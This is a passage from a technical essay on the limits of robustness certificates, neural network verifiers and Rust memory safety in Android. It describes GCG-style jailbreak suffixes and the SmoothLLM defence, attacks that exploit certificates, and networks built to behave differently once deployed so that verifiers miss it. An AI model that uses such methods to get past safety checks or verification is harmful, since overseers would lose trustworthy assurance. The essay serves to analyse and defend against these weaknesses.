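A radius is valid only if the program that computed it followed the procedure in the theorem. AuditVotes, a published defence with freely available code, adds a filter to randomized smoothing that discards every noisy copy on which the network's confidence is 0.9 or less. It then counts votes among the remaining copies and puts the winning label's share into the usual formula for the radius. Khilji and colleagues show that the theorem does not permit this, because it concerns a label's share of all the noisy copies. If the filter discards nine copies in ten, a label with 90 percent of the remaining votes has only 9 percent of the total. The number of discarded copies also varies as the image changes.

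In one example, the "picture" is a single number, −0.1. The noise has σ = 1, and the filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which get label A, or above 1, which get label B. Label A gets 57.6 percent of the remaining votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry, the result of the vote flips at zero, which is only 0.1 away.

For the released CIFAR-10 classifier with the filter, the formula gave a certified accuracy of 60 percent at radius 0.5, but a valid calculation for the same filtered votes supported only 32 percent. Plain smoothing gives 39 percent, so the filter lowered the provable accuracy by 7 percentage points, although the formula showed a gain of 21. Khilji and colleagues also searched for label changes inside the reported radii and confirmed them for 12 of 128 pictures, which they had chosen without looking at the classifier's output.

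Those 12 certificates were false. Rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic can also invalidate a certificate. Most attacks that researchers have aimed at certified classifiers, however, leave the certificates true.

### Wrong labels with valid certificates

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change in the classifier's label, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. Papers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but if the label is already wrong, the nearest change may correct it.

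One example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label, with an estimated probability of 0.75. At σ = 0.5, the formula would give every picture a radius of 0.34. All the certificates would be true, even though the classifier is useless. Certified accuracy would reveal this because it counts only correct labels, but calculating it requires knowing those labels, which nobody does in ordinary use.

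An attacker can alter a picture so that the classifier gives it a wrong label with a large certified radius. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) looked for changes that were large in L2 distance but hard for a person to notice. Their program favoured smooth changes that made regions lighter or darker without shifting the colours much, and it searched for a picture whose noisy copies would nearly all get the same wrong label. In one case, the classifier labelled an altered picture of a black swan as a hook and issued a large radius. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every picture that the smoothed classifier labelled. When the changes had to be the same in all three colours, it still succeeded 98.5 percent of the time.

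The attacked pictures often received larger radii than natural ones:

| Test set | σ | Mean radius, natural pictures | Mean radius, attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

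Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked pictures had larger radii on average across their settings, but their figures for ImageNet contradict this at the two higher noise levels. They tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet photograph, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. They also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers certified with interval bounds. In the results table, between a third and a half of the attacked pictures on average got a wrong label with a certificate, though the text gives about 15 percent for one of the settings.

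These certificates are all correct. The attacked picture lies outside the certified radius around the original, well inside a region where the classifier consistently gives the wrong answer. A large radius is therefore not evidence that a label is right or that nobody has tampered with the picture.

### Changes that should alter the label

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when the image has changed into something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), using an MNIST digit classifier with 87 percent certified accuracy at an L∞ distance of 0.4, which means that every pixel may change by up to 0.4 at once.

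For each of 100 digits, a program found the most similar training picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit's pixel values towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. At least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label for 37 percent of the program's pictures and 88 percent of the handmade ones.

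The classifier kept the original label on 96 percent of the program's pictures, much as certified. It therefore agreed with the human labels on only 63 percent of those pictures, and on 12 percent of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but reading the 87 percent as accuracy under attack assumes that a change within the limit never alters what a picture shows, and at a limit of 0.4 a person with an image editor can turn one digit into another.

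Other defended networks had the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested several networks on the program's pictures that people had given a new label. A network with no defence agreed with the people 51 percent of the time, while five networks built to resist attacks agreed between 8 and 27 percent. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not remove it.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the original task. If a measure always put pictures with the same true label closer together than pictures with different labels, a program could label any new picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest known example, without the neural network. The "leftpad" proofs left out visual alignment partly for the same reason.

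The finding matters less for photographs at the radii that researchers can certify today. In two ImageNet photographs, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry. The L2 distances between the original and altered photographs were 19 and 22, at least six times the largest ImageNet radius that Cohen and colleagues reported. Tramèr and colleagues expect the conflict to appear on photographs once certified radii become large enough. Even now, a larger certified radius is not always an improvement.

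### How certificates can help an attacker

Ghiasi and colleagues wanted the attacked picture to have a strong certificate. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a later attack that uses certificates to find the smallest change that alters the label. The attack starts at the original picture and jumps just beyond its certified radius, since the label cannot change inside it. It repeats this from each new position until the label changes. The altered picture has its own certified radius, within which the wrong label cannot change, so the attack can move back towards the original without losing the wrong label. This makes the alteration smaller and harder for a person to notice.

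On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attack changed the label of 91 percent of images. For 87 percent of those, it found a smaller change than any of four other attacks did. The median change was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD, a standard gradient attack and the best of the other four, and the search took about a quarter of the time.

The ImageNet results are less clear. At the same noise level, the attack succeeded on 63 percent of photographs and PGD on 82 percent. The attack's median change was much smaller than PGD's, 1.14 against 2.05, but each median covers only the photographs on which that attack succeeded, so an attack that fails on difficult photographs will look better.

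Cullen and colleagues advise operators to publish only the label. Withholding only the radius is not enough, because an attacker who knows σ and the vote shares can calculate it. Their attack still beat the others when it used an estimate of σ. Secrecy also does little against an attacker who has a copy of the classifier and can certify images without the operator. It should help most when an attacker can only send images to a remote service, though even then the attacker might train a substitute classifier.

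### What certificates are good for

None of these attacks made a valid certificate false. If a defender knows that an attacker cannot change a picture by more than R, a certified radius of R means that no attack will change the answer. It also means that the picture cannot be the result of a change smaller than R to another picture that the classifier would have labelled differently. The black swan passed only because the attackers had made a change larger than R.

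In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker with a known limit. That limit is hard to know. Someone who can alter a digital picture can usually alter it by more than 0.003 per value, and the theorem doesn't prevent larger changes. The guarantee is more useful where something outside the classifier limits the size of the change, such as a sensor with a known maximum error.

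Certificates are also a fair way to compare classifiers. Testing with attacks gives an upper bound on robustness, which a better attack may lower. Certified accuracy is a lower bound that no future attack can reduce, apart from the small chance of sampling error. This was a real advance for researchers who had watched one defence after another fail. The comparison is fair only if everyone uses the same test pictures, the same distance and a valid proof. The AuditVotes figures show how misleading a comparison can be when the proof is missing.

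There is less evidence of false assurance than the criticism might suggest. The position paper warns of "security theater" and of operators who see the word "guarantee" and skip other precautions, but it does not name an operator who has done so, and it describes certification research as still far from practical use. Some published descriptions do overstate the guarantee. Ghiasi and colleagues introduce certified classifiers as offering a rigorous guarantee that an input "is not adversarially manipulated". The theorem does not support a claim that broad, and their own attack disproves it.

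### Certificates for language models

Language models have a similar weakness. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. In one family of jailbreaks, a program called GCG searches for a string of odd-looking characters that makes the chatbot comply when someone adds it to the end of the request.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) noticed in *SmoothLLM* that these strings are fragile. For some kinds of alteration, randomly changing 10 percent of a string's characters cut the attack's success rate to below 1 percent. Their defence makes several copies of the whole prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and runs the chatbot on all of them. A separate check classifies each response as harmful or harmless. The defence then returns a response from the majority group, so the user gets a harmless response unless more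 than half are harmful.

The certificate gives the probability that this defence works. It assumes k-instability, which means that an attack string fails if at least k of its characters have changed and succeeds otherwise. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, the last 100 of which are the attack string, and the defence alters 24 characters at random. On average, 10 of those fall in the attack string, and the chance that at least 6 do is 97.8 percent. If k is 6, that is also the chance that any one altered copy of the prompt is harmless. With ten copies, the defence fails only if at least six are harmful, which by this calculation happens about once in 44 million attempts.

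This tiny failure rate depends entirely on the assumption that sufficiently altered attacks fail, which is most of what a user would want proved. The theorem for images needs no assumption about the classifier or the attacker's method. Robey and colleagues call their assumption "simplifying" and present their measurements as support for it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same assumption in its certificate for SmoothLLM. That certificate also assumes that the check for harmful responses never makes a mistake.

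Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested k-instability on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two fairly small open models from 2023, and found that it "rarely holds in practice". Attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but the success rate levelled off above zero. For GCG against Llama 2, their fitted curve flattens out at 1.3 percent for one way of altering characters and 4.3 percent for another. Jailbreaks that use ordinary language to persuade the model, such as those generated by the program PAIR, tolerated more changes than GCG's strings.

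Their replacement certificate allows an altered attack to succeed with some probability ε. With ε = 0.05 and the other numbers as before, the chance that the defence fails rises to about 1 in 48,000, nearly a thousand times higher than under the original assumption. That would still be excellent if it were true of every prompt.

The data do not establish that, because Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from success rates averaged over many prompts, while their theorem needs a limit for the particular prompt an attacker sends. An average of 5 percent could mean that every attack string survives one alteration in twenty, in which case voting works very well, or that one string in twenty survives almost any alteration, in which case voting does nothing to stop that string. An attacker would look for such resistant strings and reuse them. Their analysis also leaves out attackers who adapt to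 the random changes while the defence is running, and they warn that the fitted curves may not carry over to other models or attacks.

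## Verified neural networks that behave differently once deployed

A neural network verifier analyses the network's weights, as interval bound propagation does, whereas randomized smoothing does not. It computes bounds on the outputs that hold for every input in a given region, such as all pictures within some distance of one picture. It certifies a label if the bounds show that the label's score stays higher than every other score throughout the region.

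Most verifiers prove that a network's answer stays the same within a region of inputs, but they prove it for a formal model that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. A verified network can therefore change its answer inside a region where the proof rules that out. In honestly trained networks, researchers have had to search for pictures that cause this at the very edge of what the verifier accepts, but someone who supplies the network can make it happen with ordinary pictures.

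### Exact and rounded arithmetic

A single-precision number has 24 binary digits of precision. Near 10⁸, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again. The order of a calculation then matters:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

In double precision, which has 53 binary digits, both expressions give 1.

Each unit in a neural network adds up a list of products, often hundreds or thousands of them. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many pictures the network handles at once. A GPU that splits the additions among parallel threads may also change the order from one run to the next. The same weights can therefore give slightly different scores on different machines.

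Most verifiers don't model rounding in the deployed network because exact numbers are much easier to reason about. The verifier's own arithmetic also rounds, so careful designers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This keeps the bounds valid for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but not necessarily for the deployed network.

### Breaking a verified claim

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) is an early demonstration that rounding alone can make a verified claim false. Jia and Rinard trained two small networks to resist attack, one on MNIST digits and one on CIFAR-10 photographs. They checked both with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which should either prove the claim or find a counterexample if given enough time.

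Jia and Rinard dimmed a test picture until MIPVerify could only just certify that no change within the allowed distance would alter its label. They then used the verifier to find the picture within that distance where the label's score had the smallest lead over the others. That lead was close to zero, often smaller than the rounding error in the network's scores, so tiny random changes to this second picture could make the running network choose a different label, inside the region that MIPVerify had declared safe.

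Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 pictures from each collection, with five ways of running the network in the PyTorch library. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they succeeded with 25 of the 32 under a fast GPU method with larger rounding errors, but only 6 under another GPU method. Many attempts failed because the verifier ran out of time before the search got close enough to the edge.

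False certifications were harder to get from incomplete verifiers, which use looser bounds and sometimes return "unknown". CROWN, one such verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify images so close to the limit of robustness. This protection was accidental, and when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, they found counterexamples to CROWN's claims under all five methods of calculation.

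### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the exact network, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network could produce. The paper shows, using only addition, that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

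Interval arithmetic with outward rounding gives a range that contains the exact sum. The range also contains the floating-point sum if the machine uses the same precision and adds the numbers in the same order as the verifier, but it may not if the order differs. For example, a verifier that adds 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 from left to right in single precision gets 2 and then 16,777,218. Neither step needs rounding, so its range is that single value. A machine that starts with the large number computes 16,777,216 + 1, which rounds back to 16,777,216 because single precision can't represent every whole number above 2²⁴ (16,777,216). It loses the second 1 in the same way, so its answer is outside the verifier's range.

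A verifier could cover every order of addition if it could find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Szász and colleagues prove that adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the smallest result. They suspect, but have not proved, that finding these orders is NP-hard in general, which would make an efficient solution unlikely. More advanced methods track how each unit depends on the inputs rather than only its range. They have the same problem because, for a sum of constants, they reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it.

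Szász and colleagues then built networks that exploit the gap. They inserted a few units into an ordinary MNIST network to compute sums like the ones above. The results depend on the precision or order of the machine's arithmetic, and they switch the network between right and wrong answers, whatever picture it receives. Accuracy was 98.11 percent in one state and 0.11 percent in the other. One of these networks, running in PyTorch on a GPU, gave wrong answers when it received pictures one at a time and right answers when they came in batches of ten.

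The experiment ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test pictures. A verifier caught the hidden behaviour if it refused to certify any of them. One type of network detected numerical precision, and three detected the order of operations. The third of these was designed to be the hardest for a verifier to catch.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed |
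| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed |

According to Szász and colleagues, the four verifiers that caught the second order network did so by luck, because nothing in their design guarantees that they would catch it.

Some of these misses are worse than others. The third order network never misbehaved in any of the eight combinations of library, processor and batch size that Szász and colleagues tried, so certificates for it would have held in all of them. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because it is very hard to list every order that a complex system might use. The precision failures would matter less if each verifier's documentation limited its certificates to one number format, but the developers of DeepPoly and DeepZ presented them as sound under floating-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues also cite an explicit claim in the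 user manual for ERAN, the software package that contains both, that it is sound in settings where the order can vary. If they read the manual correctly, the tool's makers gave users false assurance.

### Accidental errors and hostile suppliers

The best measurements of how much rounding matters come from Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). He tested a Lipschitz certifier, which bounds how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. The certifier's code has a machine-checked proof and calculates with exact fractions, so only rounding in the network itself could make its certificates false.

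Murray found false certificates for all three of the honestly trained networks he tested, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The usual radii for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3, tens of thousands of times larger. At those radii, he searched around each certified test picture for another ordinary image file with a different label and found none, though such a search can miss them. The problem grows as precision falls. When the same networks ran in half precision, which has 11 binary digits, the radii of the false certificates rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

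Jia and Rinard had broken claims about much larger regions, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST. This worked because a complete verifier accepts pictures right up to the edge of robustness, and they had dimmed their pictures to reach that edge. Murray's certifier overestimates how fast the scores can change, which usually leaves enough margin to cover the rounding error.

The slack does not protect against a hostile supplier. Murray altered the same three networks by adding large constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. In the MNIST network, this multiplied the rounding error by about a million, while accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 were false, or 7.9 percent of those issued.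 The certifier's proof was still correct, but it applied to a formal model in which the added constants made almost no difference.

This matters most to an organisation that accepts a network from an outsider because it passed verification. The supplier could also hide bad behaviour without exploiting rounding. A verifier usually checks small regions around chosen pictures, so even a sound verifier could pass a network that misbehaves whenever a picture contains some unusual mark. Ordinary testing also helps. Measuring the accuracy of Szász and colleagues' networks on the machine and with the batch size intended for deployment would reveal a score of 0.11 percent, though a more careful attacker would corrupt fewer answers to avoid detection. For an honestly trained network in single precision, rounding is a much smaller worry than whether the certified region covers the input changes that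 will occur in practice.

### Remedies and what they cost

A verifier can widen its bounds to allow for rounding error. When a machine adds n products in single precision, the total error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸, the three terms' absolute values add up to about 2 × 10⁸, so the allowance is about 36. A verifier that includes this allowance has to treat both 0 and 1 as possible results, so the trick no longer works. It doesn't have to search for the worst order, which is the step that Szász and colleagues expected to take so much computation.

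Murray carries an allowance for rounding error through every layer of the network. His certifier rejected every false certificate he had found and certified nothing at the usual radii for the sabotaged networks. It takes a few milliseconds per picture on a laptop. Allowing for rounding lowered the certified share of test pictures only from 95.7 to 95.5 percent on MNIST, but from 46.1 to 18.9 percent on CIFAR-10. Comparing the network with a double-precision run before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 33.0 percent. The method certifies nothing in half precision. ERAN's single-precision analysis, which also allows for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five networks in Murray's comparison.

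The new certificates have assumptions too. They require standard rounding rules, and Murray leaves for future work specialised accelerators and fused operations, which combine several steps into one. He ran his networks in his own simple program rather than in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, because TensorFlow replaces extremely small single-precision numbers with zero. The mathematics has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not.

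Another approach is to translate the network into C code and check the exact floating-point behaviour with a general software verifier. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 912 problems. In its basic configuration, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 without a mistake and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved 371 but also reported 121 violations that did not exist.

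Integer networks avoid the problem because integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum overflows. Jia and Rinard recommended such networks but warned that researchers knew much less about training them to resist attack. They may also be less accurate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of networks for recognising German traffic signs. One whose parameters were all +1 or −1 reached 81.5 percent accuracy, while one that also had 2,368 ordinary parameters reached 96.5 percent. The comparison is rough, since the first network received smaller pictures.

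The last option is to keep the environment constant. If the order, precision and rounding of the calculations never vary, interval methods become practically sound as long as the verifier follows the same steps as the machine. But the operator has to know those steps in full and repeat the verification whenever a change to the library, processor or batch size alters them. Operators may also have to give up faster calculation methods. Neither Jia and Rinard nor Szász and colleagues quantify these drawbacks.

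### What changed in 2026

The annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, changed its rules in 2026. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of one program on an ordinary processor. If the output misses the target by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool gets its points, but the result cannot count against another tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so borderline verdicts are reproducible but specific to that program.

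The competition's rules settle disputes between tools without requiring any of them to account for rounding in the network. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026, among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. PyRAT came third that year. Its developers had claimed "floating-point soundness" without restriction in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In their 2026 entry, they limit the claim to CPUs, although PyRAT competed that year on a machine with a GPU.

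*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) also lets users specify which arithmetic a proof should cover. It is a new version of the standard language for writing verifier queries, and it requires each query to declare its number format. The old version had no way to distinguish real numbers from single precision. But declaring single precision does not settle the order of the additions, which depends on how the network file is interpreted. ONNX, the usual format for such files, still has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX, but it has not announced a release date.

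## Memory-safe code in Android

Android offers the strongest evidence that a narrow guarantee can remove a large share of real risk. Memory errors, which are mistakes in how a program uses memory, made up 76 percent of Android's security vulnerabilities in 2019 and below 20 percent in 2025. Around 2019, the Android team had begun moving new development to languages that rule out most such errors, including Rust for low-level code. Rust's compiler checks its memory-safety rules every time someone builds the program, so the code can't drift from its guarantee as DynamoDB's DNS software drifted from its design.

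### Memory errors

A program requests blocks of memory, uses them and gives them back. In C and C++, the programmer must track which blocks are still in use and how long each one is. A buffer overflow writes past the end of a block into the memory next to it. A use-after-free reads or writes a block that the program has already given back, which may now hold other data. In a data race, two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same memory without coordination, and at least one writes to it.

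Attackers can often use such a mistake to take control of the program. Google (2024) reports that memory errors tend to be more severe than other vulnerabilities, easier to reach remotely and more likely to attract attackers.

A language is memory-safe if programs that follow its rules cannot make these mistakes. In Rust, memory safety is part of type safety, and most of the checking happens before the program runs, but some has to happen while it runs. For example, when a program asks for item 12 of a list, Rust compares 12 with the list's current length and, if the item doesn't exist, crashes the program instead of allowing silent corruption.

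### Ownership and borrowing

Every value in a Rust program has one owner. When the owner goes out of scope, the compiler inserts code that frees the memory, so the programmer cannot free it too early or twice. Passing a value to another thread can transfer ownership, and the compiler then rejects any code in the first thread that still uses it.

A program can also lend a value by creating a reference to it. At any moment there may be many shared references, which normally allow only reading, or a single mutable reference, which also allows writing, but never both. This short program breaks the rule:

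```rust
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line creates a shared reference to the first item in the list. The third line adds an item, which requires a mutable reference to the whole list. The compiler rejects the third line because it cannot borrow `scores` as mutable while a shared borrow still exists.

A list occupies one continuous block of memory. If the block is full, adding an item copies everything to a larger block and frees the old one. The reference `first` would then point into freed memory, and the last line would read whatever was there. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program. In Rust, the programmer can fix the error by printing the first item before adding the new one, because the loan ends when the reference is last used.

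The rule also rejects some harmless programs. If the block had spare room, nothing would move and `first` would still be valid, but the compiler would reject the program.

### The RustBelt proof

Rust's rules could themselves be wrong, and programmers had found several cases where the compiler or a standard library allowed code that could misuse memory. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) gave the first machine-checked safety proof for a realistic part of the language.

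The hard part was that Rust's own libraries break the borrowing rules internally. One provides Cell, a container whose contents a program can change through a shared reference. This is safe because Cell gives out copies of its contents rather than references to them, and because the type checker prevents threads from sharing a Cell. No fixed list of typing rules could cover every library of this kind.

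Jung and colleagues defined each type by what code holding a value of that type may do with memory. They proved that every typing rule agrees with these definitions, and that a program that satisfies them never makes an invalid memory access and has no data races. For a library with unsafe code inside, someone must separately prove a condition derived from the definitions. They proved it for several important libraries, including Cell and the standard lock. The work also exposed a bug in the real standard library that let threads share access to a locked value even if its type was not safe to share.

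The theorem is about λRust, a small language Jung and colleagues designed to capture Rust's central features. λRust uses a simplified model of how one thread's writes to memory become visible to others, and it omits the clean-up that follows a panic, Rust's term for halting on an error. The compiler must still be trusted, and each additional library with unsafe code needs its own proof.

*RustBelt*'s guarantee covers only libraries that someone has verified, but later work sometimes omits this condition. For example, *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) says *RustBelt* showed that safe Rust code cannot misuse memory "even when using libraries that contain unsafe internals". Google describes training and extra review for Android's unsafe code, but not proofs.

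### Unsafe blocks and other gaps

Code that controls hardware or calls a C function has to do things the compiler can't check. A programmer puts such code in a block marked `unsafe`, which allows five extra operations, according to Rust's official guide to unsafe code:

- following a raw pointer, which the borrowing rules do not track
- calling functions marked unsafe, including C functions
- implementing an unsafe trait, an interface with requirements the compiler cannot check
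- using global variables that can change
- reading a union, a piece of memory that may hold any of several types

The compiler's other checks still apply inside an unsafe block. Klabnik explains in *You can't "turn off the borrow checker" in Rust* that, contrary to a common belief, these include the borrowing rules, so the compiler would reject the `scores` program there too. But a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that safe code uses, so the guarantee for the whole program depends on every unsafe block being right.

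A Rust program with no unsafe code can still fail in many ways. *Behavior not considered unsafe*, part of Rust's reference manual, lists deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever, memory leaks, in which a program never gives memory back, and the exposure of memory addresses that the system had randomised to hinder attackers. The guide to unsafe code adds that deleting the production database counts as "safe". A program can also write passwords to a public log or let the wrong user in without breaking Rust's safety rules. A panic doesn't break them either, though one in Rust code at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted many websites in November 2025.

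### Android's figures

The number of vulnerabilities due to memory errors fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so their share did not fall simply because other kinds became more common. In September 2024, Google expected 36 such vulnerabilities for the year. If the number of other vulnerabilities had stayed constant, a fall in that share from 76 to 20 percent would mean that the total had dropped by about 70 percent. That matches the first section's example with s = 0.7, in which only a great deal of complacency would cancel the benefit.

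The 70 percent is a rough estimate, because a count of vulnerabilities doesn't measure risk and Rust was not the only cause. Android developers also use Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe, and Google has hardened its older C and C++ code. Most of Android's code in 2024 was still in unsafe languages. According to Google, the fall was rapid because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, so using a safer language for new code helps long before anyone rewrites the old code.

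*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), a post on Google's blog, reports that the Android platform had about 5 million lines of Rust by November 2025, about 4 percent of them in unsafe blocks. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in that code, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with its historical figure of about 1,000 per million lines for C and C++.

The post also compares Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions and spent about 25 percent less time in review. Among medium and large changes, engineers had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes.

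Shorter reviews could mean that reviewers trust the compiler to find errors it doesn't check for. The low withdrawal rate suggests that this isn't happening on a large scale, since careless reviews should let more bad changes through. But the comparison is not an experiment, because developers chose the language for each project, and a change to an old C++ component may be harder than one to a new Rust component.

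### The thousandfold claim

Vander Stoep describes the difference in memory vulnerabilities as "a more than 1000x reduction". The Rust figure rests on a single vulnerability, so chance could have affected it a great deal. If vulnerabilities occur independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and observing one gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.025 to 5.6 for the true average. Over 5 million lines, that is about 0.005 to 1.1 per million. The C and C++ figure is still about 900 times higher than the top of that range.

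The age of the code matters too, because vulnerabilities take years to find. Google's 2024 simulation assumed that vulnerabilities decay exponentially with an average lifetime of 2.5 years, so the share found after t years is 1 − e^(−t/2.5), or 18 percent after six months. If all of Android's Rust code were only six months old, the eventual number of vulnerabilities would be about 5.5 times the number found so far, and the 900-fold gap would shrink to about 160-fold. Much of the code is older than that, so age explains only a small part of the difference.

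It is harder to adjust for differences in what the code does and how closely people have examined it. Attackers and researchers have searched Android's C and C++ code for many years, and people find more vulnerabilities where they look harder. This older code may also do riskier work, such as decoding video from untrusted sources. The post does not say which components or years the figure of 1,000 covers.

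Considering only the unsafe blocks, where Rust programmers do the work that the compiler can't check, reduces the difference in purpose. These blocks make up 4 percent of the 5 million lines, or 200,000 lines. At the historical density for C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. The expected 200 is still about 36 times the top of the Poisson range, 5.6. Vander Stoep suggests that the checks that remain in unsafe code, the extra attention from reviewers and the habit of keeping unsafe code in small, separate pieces may all contribute to the gap.

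### Two versions of one driver

Binder, the part of the kernel that carries messages between Android programs, has both a C version and a Rust version. In December 2025, a month after Google published its count, the Linux kernel developers announced a memory error in the Rust version. The error's entry in a public vulnerability database, OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025), includes a crash report from an Android 16 kernel.

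The fault was in an unsafe block that removed an item from a list. In a comment above the block, the programmer explained that this was safe because the item was always either in that list or in no list. But another function moved all the items to a temporary list, released the lock that protected them and worked through the temporary list, so two threads could change the same pointers at once. The programmer's reasoning was wrong, and the compiler couldn't catch the mistake because it doesn't check comments.

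It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* reports that the flaw was announced alongside more than 150 vulnerabilities in the kernel's C code. The headline may be too reassuring, since OSV lists the flaw's severity as 7.8 out of 10, with high possible harm to confidentiality and integrity. If this driver belongs in Google's count, the count rises from one event to two, the top of the range rises to about 1.4 per million lines, and the smallest gap falls from about 900 times to about 700 times.

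The Rust driver has since had other faults that the guarantee does not cover. In May 2026 the kernel developers disclosed that it looked up a region of memory by address without checking that the region still belonged to it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43434* explains that an attacker on the device could use this to write to pages that are normally read-only and, with a second vulnerability, might gain more privileges. In July the developers disclosed that on 32-bit kernels the driver read a list of 8-byte entries in 4-byte steps and so miscounted the remaining references to an object, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64467* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64466* describes a memory leak.

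Over roughly the same period, the C version had at least three use-after-free errors. Red Hat's *Bug 2439920 (CVE-2026-23184)* (2026) records one from February, and its *Bug 2507088 (CVE-2026-64468)* (2026) and *Bug 2507104 (CVE-2026-64469)* (2026) record two from July. In each case, one part of the driver could use an object after another part had freed it.

Three memory errors against one is far less than a thousandfold difference. The numbers are tiny, and the comparison puts the Rust driver at a disadvantage, because new code usually has more bugs than code that people have been fixing for years. Still, the comparison suggests that the average over 5 million lines overstates the benefit for drivers, which have to share memory with the rest of a C kernel.

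### The near miss

The one potential vulnerability in Google's count was in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes AVIF images. Its unsafe code could access memory past the end of an allocated block. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48530* (2025), the entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, attributes the flaw to an incorrect bounds check. Combined with other bugs, it could have let an attacker run code on a phone remotely, without any action by the user. Android's record, OSV's *ASB-A-419563680* (2025), rates the flaw critical and dates the fix to August 2025.

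Google's engineers found that an attacker could not have exploited the flaw on a phone that used Scudo, Android's default memory allocator (the software that hands out blocks of memory). Scudo surrounds large blocks with guard pages, which the processor blocks programs from accessing, so a write past the end of the image buffer would crash the program before reaching other data. The crashes also helped engineers find the bug, but the crash reports did not make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response. Google has since corrected the reports.

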